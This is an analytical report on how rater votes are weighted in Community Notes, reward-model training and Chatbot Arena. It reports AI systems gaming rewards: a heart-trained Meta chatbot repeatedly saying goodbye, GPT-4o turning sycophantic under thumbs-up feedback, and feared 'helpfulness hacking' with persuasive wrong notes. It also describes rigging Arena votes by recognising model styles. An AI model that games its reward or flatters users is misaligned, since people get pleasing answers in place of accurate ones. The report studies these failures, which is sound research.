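Squaring makes the protection look stronger than it is. In the best case, squared movement fell by 39%, which means scores typically moved 22% less. The attacks still worked, and Goyal and colleagues don't say how many notes the attacks would have pushed below the publication threshold.

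The method resisted the smallest attack least, because each attacker cast only 10 dishonest votes, which did little damage to a record of 50 or more real ones. Someone who wants to influence only one note risks even less. Suppose a rater has rated 99 notes exactly in line with their quality and then votes against one good note, giving it a stripped rating of −0.4 when its score is 0.4. If the notes are all equally far from zero and we ignore the penalty, the rater's sensitivity falls from 1 to 0.98.

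Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could rate honestly for a while to build influence and then use it on a few targets, and they offer no guarantee against this. New accounts start with a sensitivity of 1, so an attacker has ordinary influence even without a record. The researchers suggest starting people at 0 instead, which would make them earn their influence but would slow scoring.

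QS-MF works much better against people who vote badly all the time. In another test, the researchers corrupted up to 100,000 of 172,780 active raters. A third of these voted by party, a third voted at random, and a third always voted "helpful". In a random pair of one honest and one corrupted rater, the honest one had the higher sensitivity about 96% of the time.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

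*Auditing the Auditors* proposes a different solution. Its two-stage method first runs the ordinary Community Notes algorithm and records how far each rating was from its prediction. It then gives each rater the weight

wᵤ = 1 / (average squared prediction error for rater u)

and runs the algorithm again with these weights. A rater whose votes are typically 0.1 away from the prediction gets a weight of 100, and one whose votes are typically 0.4 away gets 6.25. The method caps weights at 10,000. They can therefore differ far more than QS-MF's sensitivities, where the top 1% of raters have only about three times the influence of the bottom 1%.

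This method aims to avoid penalizing raters for disagreeing with the majority. Someone who consistently takes the minority side is predictable once the algorithm accounts for their viewpoint, so they keep their influence. This fixes the problem with Rating Impact, at least in the formula. The researchers prove that, when everybody reports honestly, these weights give the most precise note scores of any fixed rater weights. The proof assumes that all raters respond equally to quality and differ only in how noisy their ratings are.

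On ratings from mid-2023 to mid-2024, the method lowered the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 5.7%. This difference makes sense if the method mostly improves predictions for people who were already easy to predict. The weights make the algorithm fit those people's ratings more closely than everyone else's, so small errors shrink and large ones remain.

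Goyal and colleagues considered weights of this kind and rejected them. They calculated the weights for the 2024 data and found that raters further from the political centre got sharply higher ones. The weights also favour anyone who calls every note helpful, because such a rater is as easy to predict as a party-line voter. A rater with an unusual mix of opinions is harder to predict and gets less weight, even if they read each note carefully.

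Suppose one rater votes purely by party, and the algorithm predicts their votes correctly except that it expects them to respond to quality. If note scores are typically 0.2 away from zero, the predictions will be off by about 0.2, and the rater's weight will be about 1 / 0.2², or 25. A second rater responds to quality as the algorithm expects, but with random errors of about 0.3, so their weight is 1 / 0.3², or about 11. The partisan rater counts more than twice as much, although their votes contain no information about quality.

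QS-MF assumes that raters differ only in sensitivity, while the two-stage method assumes that they differ only in noise. If people differ in both, the standard statistical solution is to weight each stripped rating by ρᵤ / σᵤ², the rater's sensitivity divided by the variance of their noise. The partisan would then get a weight of zero however predictable they were, and a careful rater would still count for more than an erratic one.

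### What test would decide between them

The 28% improvement and the 26% to 40% savings don't show which method is better, because the first measures how well ratings are predicted and the second how quickly note scores settle. Knowing how partisans will vote helps with predicting ratings. QS-MF reduced the squared error in predicting hidden ratings by only 2.6%, but prediction wasn't its purpose. Goyal and colleagues showed that predictability weights favour partisans, but not how much this distorts the final note scores. If partisans on both sides get equally heavy weights, the bridging formula may cancel out much of the bias.

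A fair comparison of the two methods needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the ratings. Researchers could ask a politically balanced panel of fact-checkers to judge several hundred notes without seeing any votes. They should concentrate on notes that only one method would publish, since both would make the same decision on the rest. They could then give both methods the same first 20 or 40 ratings and see which method's scores were closer to the panel's. They could also add the same hostile votes to both to test how well each resists attack.

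That comparison would leave out how raters react once they know the rules. Under the two-stage method, a rater who wanted more influence could vote the party line every time. Under QS-MF, the same rater could try to guess each note's final score, which brings back some of the pressure to conform. Neither team tested how raters would react. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign raters to different rules and tell them how their votes would be weighted.

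### Calibrating each rater of model answers

In reward data, raters may differ in how they use a rating scale even if they agree about which answers are good. One person may give most answers between 70 and 90 out of 100, and another may use the whole scale. *PEBS* corrects for this after the reward model has been trained. For each rater it fits a straight line from the reward model's score r to that person's own ratings:

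rating = slope × r + offset

With only a few ratings per person, these lines would be unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters really differ and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose the average offset is 60 and one rater's own data suggest 80. If V equals τ², then ω is 0.5 and the method uses 70. With four times as much data, V falls to a quarter, ω rises to 0.8, and the method uses 76.

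In a test on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a single line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines reduced this to 23.7, and moving them towards the average reduced it to 23.3, a total improvement of 8.6%. On PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, the improvement was 9.7%. Demographics were a poor substitute. Of six characteristics tested, only gender was clearly related to a rater's offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

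This is calibration rather than weighting. It can't change which of two answers the reward model ranks higher for a given rater, because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order, so accuracy at predicting choices was 68.3% both before and after. Most of the benefit came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, compared with 0.7% for the slopes alone. The offset cancels out when one person compares two answers, because it shifts both ratings equally. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordered preferences instead of scores out of 100, the improvement was only 0.5%.

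Calibration could still matter where developers average raters' scores. Suppose one rater gives answer A 90 and answer B 10, while two others each give A 50 and B 60. A wins with an average of 63 to B's 43, although two of the three raters prefer B. The first rater has more influence because they use more of the scale. They may care more about the difference, or they may habitually use extreme numbers, and developers can't tell which from the scores alone.

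*PEBS* also reports results from training new language models on preference pairs relabelled with the calibrated rewards. Accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 12.9 percentage points for one model and 8.8 for another, though the second result comes from a single training run.

Calibration made predictions worse for 28% of PRISM raters, and it reliably helped only people with at least five ratings. In a test on ratings of answers' coherence, it more than doubled the error for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. Because the method moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average, it may also erase real differences in groups that contributed little data.

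### Sensitivity in comparisons

The closest equivalent to QS-MF's sensitivity in reward data is a number that Liu and colleagues call a rater's rationality. In the usual version, it multiplies the difference between two rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater u prefers A to B) = σ(ρᵤ × (r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is higher by 2.2, a rater with ρᵤ = 1 will choose it 90% of the time, one with ρᵤ = 0.2 will choose it 61% of the time, and one with ρᵤ = 0 will choose it 50% of the time. In training, choices by raters with a low ρᵤ affect the rewards less. Liu and colleagues point out that developers could also use these estimates when collecting data, to decide which rater to ask about each comparison.

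This formula has no term for viewpoint, so a careful rater with unusual tastes looks the same as a careless one. A full equivalent of QS-MF would add one, for example by giving each answer both a quality score and a position on a scale of tastes. Goyal and colleagues tested their method only on Community Notes, where dozens of people often rate the same note. But many comparisons in reward data have only one rater, so a model would have to infer each answer's score and position mainly from the text of the answers.

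*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives each comparison its own weight and estimates nothing about raters. This lets the method treat any choice it failed to predict as a mistake, so it has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and penalise low weights. A minority's sincere choices may be the ones it fails to predict, and a weight below one half would count them in reverse.

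### Comparing raters with themselves

A rater's consistency can be measured without comparing them to other raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four checks: whether a rater's judgment stays the same when an item is repeated, when it is reworded, when the two answers being compared swap places, and when different items raise the same issue. The rater's reliability score, which multiplies their part of the loss, could be the average or the lowest of these results.

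To measure how common inconsistency is, the researchers looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. This happened in 20% of such pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a reworded version of the request.

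A different measure of consistency compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. Leaving out the raters who were inconsistent by this measure changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. Someone who rates every prompt about a theme the same way would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes between mild and serious cases. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the verdicts stricter.

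In the simulations in the paper's appendix, drawing panels of five raters only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Any selection of raters changes some verdicts, so a developer can't use the number of changes to decide which half to trust.

The weighted loss is only a proposal, and Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model. A trial would be fairly cheap. They recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could train one reward model with the weights and one without, then compare them on judgements from people whose ratings weren't used to set the weights.

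Consistency wouldn't protect against manipulation even if a trial succeeded. A rater who reads "helpful" as "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" can be perfectly consistent, and so can one who always picks the longer answer. A paid rater who secretly passes the work to a language model may score better than an honest one, because the model can give the same answer every time an item is repeated.

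## What happened when public votes were used to train models

Several developers have trained models on votes that people cast for other reasons, such as Reddit upvotes, emoji reactions to a chatbot and Community Notes ratings. These cases are the most direct evidence of which problems carry over from platforms to reward data. The voters may want different things from the people who will use the model, and they may upvote a comment because it's funny rather than correct. A signal that was harmless when developers only measured it can also become misleading once a model is trained to maximize it. For example, cheerful answers may get more votes because they tend to be good, but a model trained to win votes can learn to give cheerful answers that aren't good.

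### Reddit and Stack Exchange

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first trained preference models on millions of pairs of texts (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). The pairs from Reddit and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were based on public votes, while those from Wikipedia came from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The researchers then trained the same models on much smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as judging summaries or answering ethics questions.

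The warm-up helped most when task data were scarce. With 500 task pairs, it clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters, but it helped less with 5,000.

A model trained only to label each Reddit comment "good" or "bad" did about 5 percentage points better after 500 task pairs than a model trained to rank the comments exactly, and 2 points better after 5,000. The researchers suspect that the ranking model first had to unlearn Reddit's ranking. If so, the problem was what the votes measured, because the qualities that make a Reddit comment better differ from those that make a summary better. Optimization is unlikely to have done much harm, since the models were trained on the task data last and tested only on how well they recognised good answers.

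The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), released for training reward models, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is no older than the other. For example, if a comment from noon has 30 points and one from 3 p.m. has 50, SHP labels the later comment as preferred because it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out.

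This rule removes the head start but not herding, as SHP's creators acknowledge. It also excludes every pair in which the better answer came first. If people who comment later tend to write longer answers, a model trained on the remaining pairs could learn to prefer longer answers even if voters don't.

Many labels may also depend on very few votes. A comment needs a score of only 2 to be included, so a later comment with a score of 3 counts as better than an earlier one with a score of 2. One more upvote for the earlier comment would have kept the pair out of the dataset. SHP's creators suggest using only pairs in which one score is at least double the other. This gives the rest a weight of zero, though a pair with scores of 4 and 2 would still qualify. On cooking questions, applying this filter and limiting each post to five pairs made a model more accurate on most test pairs.

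The voters aren't typical of the public either, since Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Their preferences also vary by community. About 11% of the pairs come from r/changemyview, where people may upvote an argument because it is persuasive. Another 6% come from a legal advice community, where a persuasive answer can be wrong. (SHP includes only posts from before 2023, so it doesn't contain the Zurich team's AI comments.) A model trained on all 18 communities predicted about 72% of preferences correctly, but models trained on a single community did poorly on unrelated ones.

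Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* later added Stack Exchange votes. But forum votes are mostly on text written by people, while developers need to compare answers from their own models. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that developers usually have trained annotators compare those answers under written guidelines instead. For mathematics and code, developers can skip votes and reward answers that match a known solution or pass software tests, as described in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

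### Meta's heart emojis

Han and colleagues at Meta worried that expert annotators don't want the same things as ordinary users, so they used "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million replies in which 10% had one. They trained a reward model called P[Love] on this set to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart.

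They chose hearts partly because people who left them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of a user's first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and someone who already enjoys the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

P[Love] predicted changes in hearts very well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested them on users. But Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly to get hearts.

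The researchers then trained models using P[Love] combined with a helpfulness reward based on annotators' comparisons and a separate safety reward. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] varied. Users were randomly assigned to the three versions, and the table compares the results.

| Weight on love | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
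|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even with a million prompts per version, the smaller gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, but helpfulness fell by 16% and safety scores fell too.

They also found reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The version with the highest weight on love sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

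The goodbyes came from the training data, in which replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If they also got hearts at twice the average rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain presumably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The gain was largest in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat.

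Part of the problem was that people left hearts mostly in emotional conversations, so those who wanted a spreadsheet formula had little influence on P[Love]. Weighting the votes could correct this, for example by giving each kind of conversation the same total influence. It wouldn't fix the goodbyes, because someone who leaves a heart at the end of a chat may be grateful for the whole conversation, but P[Love] credits only the last reply.

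Users also seldom leave hearts when the chatbot properly refuses a dangerous request, so P[Love] sometimes gave refusals low scores. Filtering these cases out of the data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the safety reward instead. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also gets a high helpfulness score, because in a weighted sum enough predicted hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer.

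### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

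OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI published neither the weights nor a test of the update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the ratings made.

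Adding a reward can weaken another one. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main reward is 0.8 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.4 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs reward 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.92 to 0.87. If the thumbs weight rises to 0.5 and the votes stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 1.05 to 1.00.

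OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the sycophancy. None of them tested for it specifically, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those trials relied partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

A more representative group of voters might not have helped much, because most people like praise. The larger problem was that a thumbs-up shows only that an answer pleased someone at the time, not whether the advice turned out well a month later. A thumbs-down may be easier to interpret, since OpenAI says it usually means that something went wrong.

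OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to predict from individual replies. People may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Another approach is to reward answers that please people who usually disagree. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose this for models that write Community Notes, and call it reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). A reward model predicts how different kinds of rater would rate a draft note. A program then calculates the note intercept from those predicted ratings, and training rewards the writing model for drafts with high intercepts.

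RLCF therefore favours drafts that both sides like over drafts that only the larger side likes, without estimating anyone's reliability. But Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to earn high helpfulness ratings with persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. They also expect a model trained only to maximise the score to settle on a bland style, and suggest an extra reward for trying new approaches.

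Errors in the predicted ratings could also distort training. If one side supplies few ratings, the reward model has less data for predicting how that side will rate notes, yet the bridging score depends heavily on those predictions. Training could then favour notes that the model wrongly predicts those raters will like. As a safeguard, the proposal still has real people rate every note before X shows it to the public. They should reject a note that appeals only to simulated raters, but they might approve a false note if it is persuasive.

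### AI-written notes on X

X began accepting notes from AI writers in September 2025. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by R Street, a think tank that opposes much AI regulation, covers the first seven months, in which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether AI or human notes did better.

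| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street: share of all notes shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street: share judged helpful among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: share of notes shown to the public | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

R Street's comparison reflects the choice of posts as well as the quality of the notes. AI writers work from a list of posts that users have flagged, while people can write notes on any post and often use them to report cryptocurrency spam. The 88.8% figure also covers only a fifth of the AI notes, because the rest had no verdict.

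Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait for users to flag a post, so its notes usually arrived later and got fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in how many passed X's threshold was too small to be reliable.

The advantage of AI notes was also uneven across political groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. Bridging depends on support from both sides, so this advantage would raise a note's score less than the average rating suggests.

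In both studies, raters were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. R Street describes a note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there. Li and Bakker's AI writer sometimes treated jokes as factual claims.

These results are better evidence about AI writing than about training on votes. Li and Bakker prompted existing models and didn't train them on ratings, though they screened drafts with a filter that X had trained on past notes. R Street didn't know which models most of the accounts used.

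X's own system is closer to the RLCF proposal. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that uses a version of the Grok model trained on Community Notes data. Another trained model discards drafts that it predicts raters will reject. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown to the public, while using only 22% of all ratings.

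The system also chooses its posts carefully, so its success can't all be due to training on ratings. It already drafts notes with both the specially trained Grok and an ordinary version. Comparing the two on the same posts would give a better estimate of what the training adds.

X limits how many notes AI writers may submit each day based on their hit rate, which gives them a strong reason to be selective. The hit rate is the number of notes judged helpful minus the number judged not helpful, divided by all eligible notes. An AI writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Human writers average about 1.4% by the same measure.

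This encourages AI writers to avoid posts on which raters are unlikely to agree, much as minority raters moved away from controversial notes after Rating Impact. X's largest feed of flagged posts included 73.4% of the posts on which human notes succeeded, but 55.8% remained after the system filtered out unpromising posts. AI writers still cover politics, and R Street found that X showed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of people's.

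The system also deletes its own notes if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first few raters more power. A small group that reached a note early might get it deleted before most people had seen it. Another part of the system uses recently deleted notes as examples of what to reject, so those early ratings could also block later notes on the same subject.

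Of the posts with a published note, 42% had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with the AI note, but some of them may never have noticed the post. High ratings also don't establish that the notes were accurate. R Street proposes addressing the shortage of ratings by adding AI raters, with less weight than human ones. That would weaken the human check if the AI raters gave high ratings to the same persuasive mistakes that the AI writers make.

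### Citations as votes

Tong and colleagues also use the name RLCF, but their method doesn't involve bridging. They treat citations as votes. They built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers from the same field and period, and labelled the paper with significantly more citations in each pair as better. Matching by period serves the same purpose as SHP's timing rule, because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

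The researchers trained a model to predict the winner of each pair from the two papers' titles and abstracts. Its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it did about as well on papers published after the training period. It also predicted peer-review scores, which suggests that it learned something broader than citation counts. The gains remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, so famous names can't explain all of the improvement.

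They then used a smaller version of this judge to train two models that propose research ideas. Each model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, the larger model beat its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when a judge with no citation training supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

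A citation takes much more effort than a click, but only people who publish papers can cite, and large research areas have more such people. Citations also don't always signal approval, since researchers cite papers to criticise them or because everyone else does. In one example from the paper, the judge favoured a new training algorithm over a method for generating data, partly because it predicted that algorithms would stay relevant longer. This reasoning may predict citations well, but a model trained to write ideas that such a judge scores highly could learn to pick popular topics instead of good questions.

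The evaluation can't rule this out, because the three other language models that picked the better ideas may share the judge's preferences. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas in experiments. Researchers could do so with a random sample of ideas from the trained and untrained models, without knowing which model proposed each one.

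## Strategic raters in preference learning and model leaderboards

Raters who know that their choices will train a model may have reasons to misreport their preferences. A campaigner might want the model to favour one side of a dispute, and a company might want it to recommend a product. Even a rater with no such aim can gain by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same model and the developer has to compromise between raters' tastes. People who leave a heart on a chatbot's reply, by contrast, probably aren't thinking about how it might train the next model.

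Suppose three raters say how cautious a model should be, and the developer uses the average. Their honest reports are 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. The rater who wants 3 could get it by reporting 6, and a report of 30 would raise the average to 11. If the developer used the median, the middle report, the result would be 2 in every case. The rater who wants 3 could move the median only by reporting less than 2, which would take the result further from 3, and the rater who wants 2 already has it.

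### How one rater can change the whole model

Real answers differ in many ways, which gives raters more to lie about. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k raters who each judge n pairs of answers chosen in advance. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as detail or warmth, and the weights differ from person to person. A dishonest rater makes up a set of weights and judges every pair by them. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across all raters, calculated from their true weights.

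The researchers prove that raters can manipulate two existing methods for people with diverse preferences. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, separately estimates how much weight each rater places on each feature, then uses cautious estimates to look for the model with the highest total reward. In the proof's example, one rater cares only about one feature (say, detail) and the other only about another (say, warmth). Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

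| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for the rater who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True reward for the rater who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the rater who wants detail also claims to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The lie makes B win, which raises the liar's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0. The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to maximize the reward of the least satisfied rater. The same lie also works on this method if the honest rater values detail and warmth equally, because the liar then appears to be the rater who would be least satisfied with answer A.

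In the worst case, one rater can destroy almost all the benefit to everyone else. In a numerical version of that proof, ten raters want accurate answers and give accuracy a weight of 1. An eleventh gives a weight of 1 to mentions of a favourite football club and cares about nothing else. Answer A scores 0.99 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Answer B scores 0.1 for mentioning the club and 0.995 for rhyming, which none of the eleven cares about. Across all eleven raters, A is worth 9.9 and B is worth 0.1.

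The football fan now claims a weight of 10 for rhyme, the most the method allows. B's apparent total becomes 9.95, just enough to beat A. The fan gains 0.1 and the other ten lose 9.9 between them. Exaggerating an interest in football wouldn't have worked, because B has so little football in it that even a weight of 10 would add only 1.

Raters who only choose between answers can't state a weight of 10, but they can imply it by being extremely consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a weight of 1 on accuracy chooses A over B about 73% of the time, while a rater with a weight of 10 on rhyme chooses the rhyming answer almost every time. Giving more weight to consistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, could therefore make this kind of lie more effective.

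Ordinary reward-model training pools everyone's comparisons and counts each choice once, however strongly the rater claims to feel. This limits how far one person can exaggerate. If all eleven raters compare A and B equally often, and the fan always chooses B, about 66% of the choices still favour A.

Pooling ranks answers by Borda count, which makes it vulnerable to a different kind of lie. Suppose five raters compare three answers in every possible pair. Three of them prefer B to A and A to C, and the other two prefer A to B and B to C. B wins eight comparisons, A wins seven and C wins none. If the two who like A best falsely choose C over B, B falls to six wins and A comes first, even though neither false vote was on a pair that included A.

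*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a more reassuring result for raters who can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly they prefer it. Training then approaches a strategyproof rule called voting by issues, which settles each question separately. But raters can't always treat questions separately, for example when three answers compete for one place.

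### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. With 100 raters, any such method will achieve at most 1% of that reward in some cases.

The proof turns an election into a training problem and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem says that if an election has at least three possible winners and no voter can ever gain by lying, one voter must be a dictator, whose favourite always wins. Suppose ten raters, one of them the dictator, compare two answers. The first is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to anyone else, and the second is worth 0.99 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others. The method has to choose the first, for a total of 1, although the second would give 9.99. The limit also applies to methods that choose at random. This is a worst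 case, though, and if the raters had similar tastes, the dictator's choice would suit nearly everyone.

To avoid the limit, the researchers add an assumption and use medians. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights from their own comparisons, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and looks for the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. In the football example, the median weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for both football and rhyme, so the fan's lie has no effect.

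The added assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently. The best level of a feature then depends only on whether its weight is positive or negative, so the median works like a separate majority vote on each feature. Raters have no reason to lie about one feature to influence another.

Real answers often bundle features, and then a rater can gain by misreporting their weights even when the system uses the median. In an example with answers A and B from the table, three raters have (detail, warmth) weights of (3, 0.6), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The median weights are 1 and 0.6, so A wins by 0.8 to 0.75. The first rater prefers B, which scores 2.25 on their own weights, to A, which scores 1.8. By claiming not to care about warmth, this rater lowers the median weight on warmth to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

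Even when the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can turn a small positive median into a negative one. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the most a rater can expect to gain by lying is proportional to

κ √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The number κ is larger when a rater's comparisons say little about some of the things the model might learn to do. They have to cover bad models as well as good ones, since a lie could push the model in any direction.

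The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose two raters slightly dislike allergy warnings in recipes and each give them a weight of −1, while a third has a serious allergy and gives them a weight of 10. The median is −1, so the model leaves the warnings out, even though the total is 8 and they do more good than harm. A method that ignores exaggeration also ignores raters who really do care ten times as much.

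Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as more raters join. Their proof assumes that the median approaches the average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around it. But if a third of all raters have the allergy, the median stays at −1 and the average at about 2.67, no matter how many people join.

Estimation errors add a second loss, with a bound that grows in proportion to k/√n, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. A developer who doubled the number of raters would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep that bound constant. The theory also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, which isn't how a neural reward model works.

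Medians don't stop someone from opening more accounts. If four fake accounts report 30 alongside the honest reports of 1, 2 and 3, the median becomes 30.

Another approach is to charge raters for the harm their reports do to others. The football fan would pay 9.9 for a gain of 0.1, so lying wouldn't be worthwhile. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses this approach alongside strategyproof training and the Bayesian truth serum. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and a developer who normally pays raters would presumably have trouble charging them.

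### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have tested strategic voting in more detail on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model and publishes a ranking. The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. By October 2026 investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A high rank is good publicity for a developer, which gives people a motive to cheat.

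Leaderboards hide model names to keep voters impartial, but models have recognisable styles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that software could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the software detected the target model. The table shows how many votes the attacker needed, and how many rounds it took to find enough pairs that included the target.

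| Change in rank | Votes | Rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Low-ranked models were easier to move, mostly because they had fewer real votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. The simulated attacker also voted on pairs without the target model, because lowering its rivals' scores can raise its rank, as in the example with answer C. Most of the experiments added 20,000 votes, which raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included it.

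The two vote counts aren't directly comparable because Huang, Nasr and colleagues count only votes on pairs that seem to include the target model, while Min and colleagues count every round. By Min and colleagues' count, moving up one place with the simpler strategy takes more than 10,000 rounds for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one. Both teams worked offline with about 1.7 million historical votes and didn't interfere with the live ranking.

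In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on about 100,000 public votes for 55 models. Manipulating fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2%, was enough to move many models up two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so a similar change there might take about 100,000. Some of its specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, still have only about as many votes as the test dataset.

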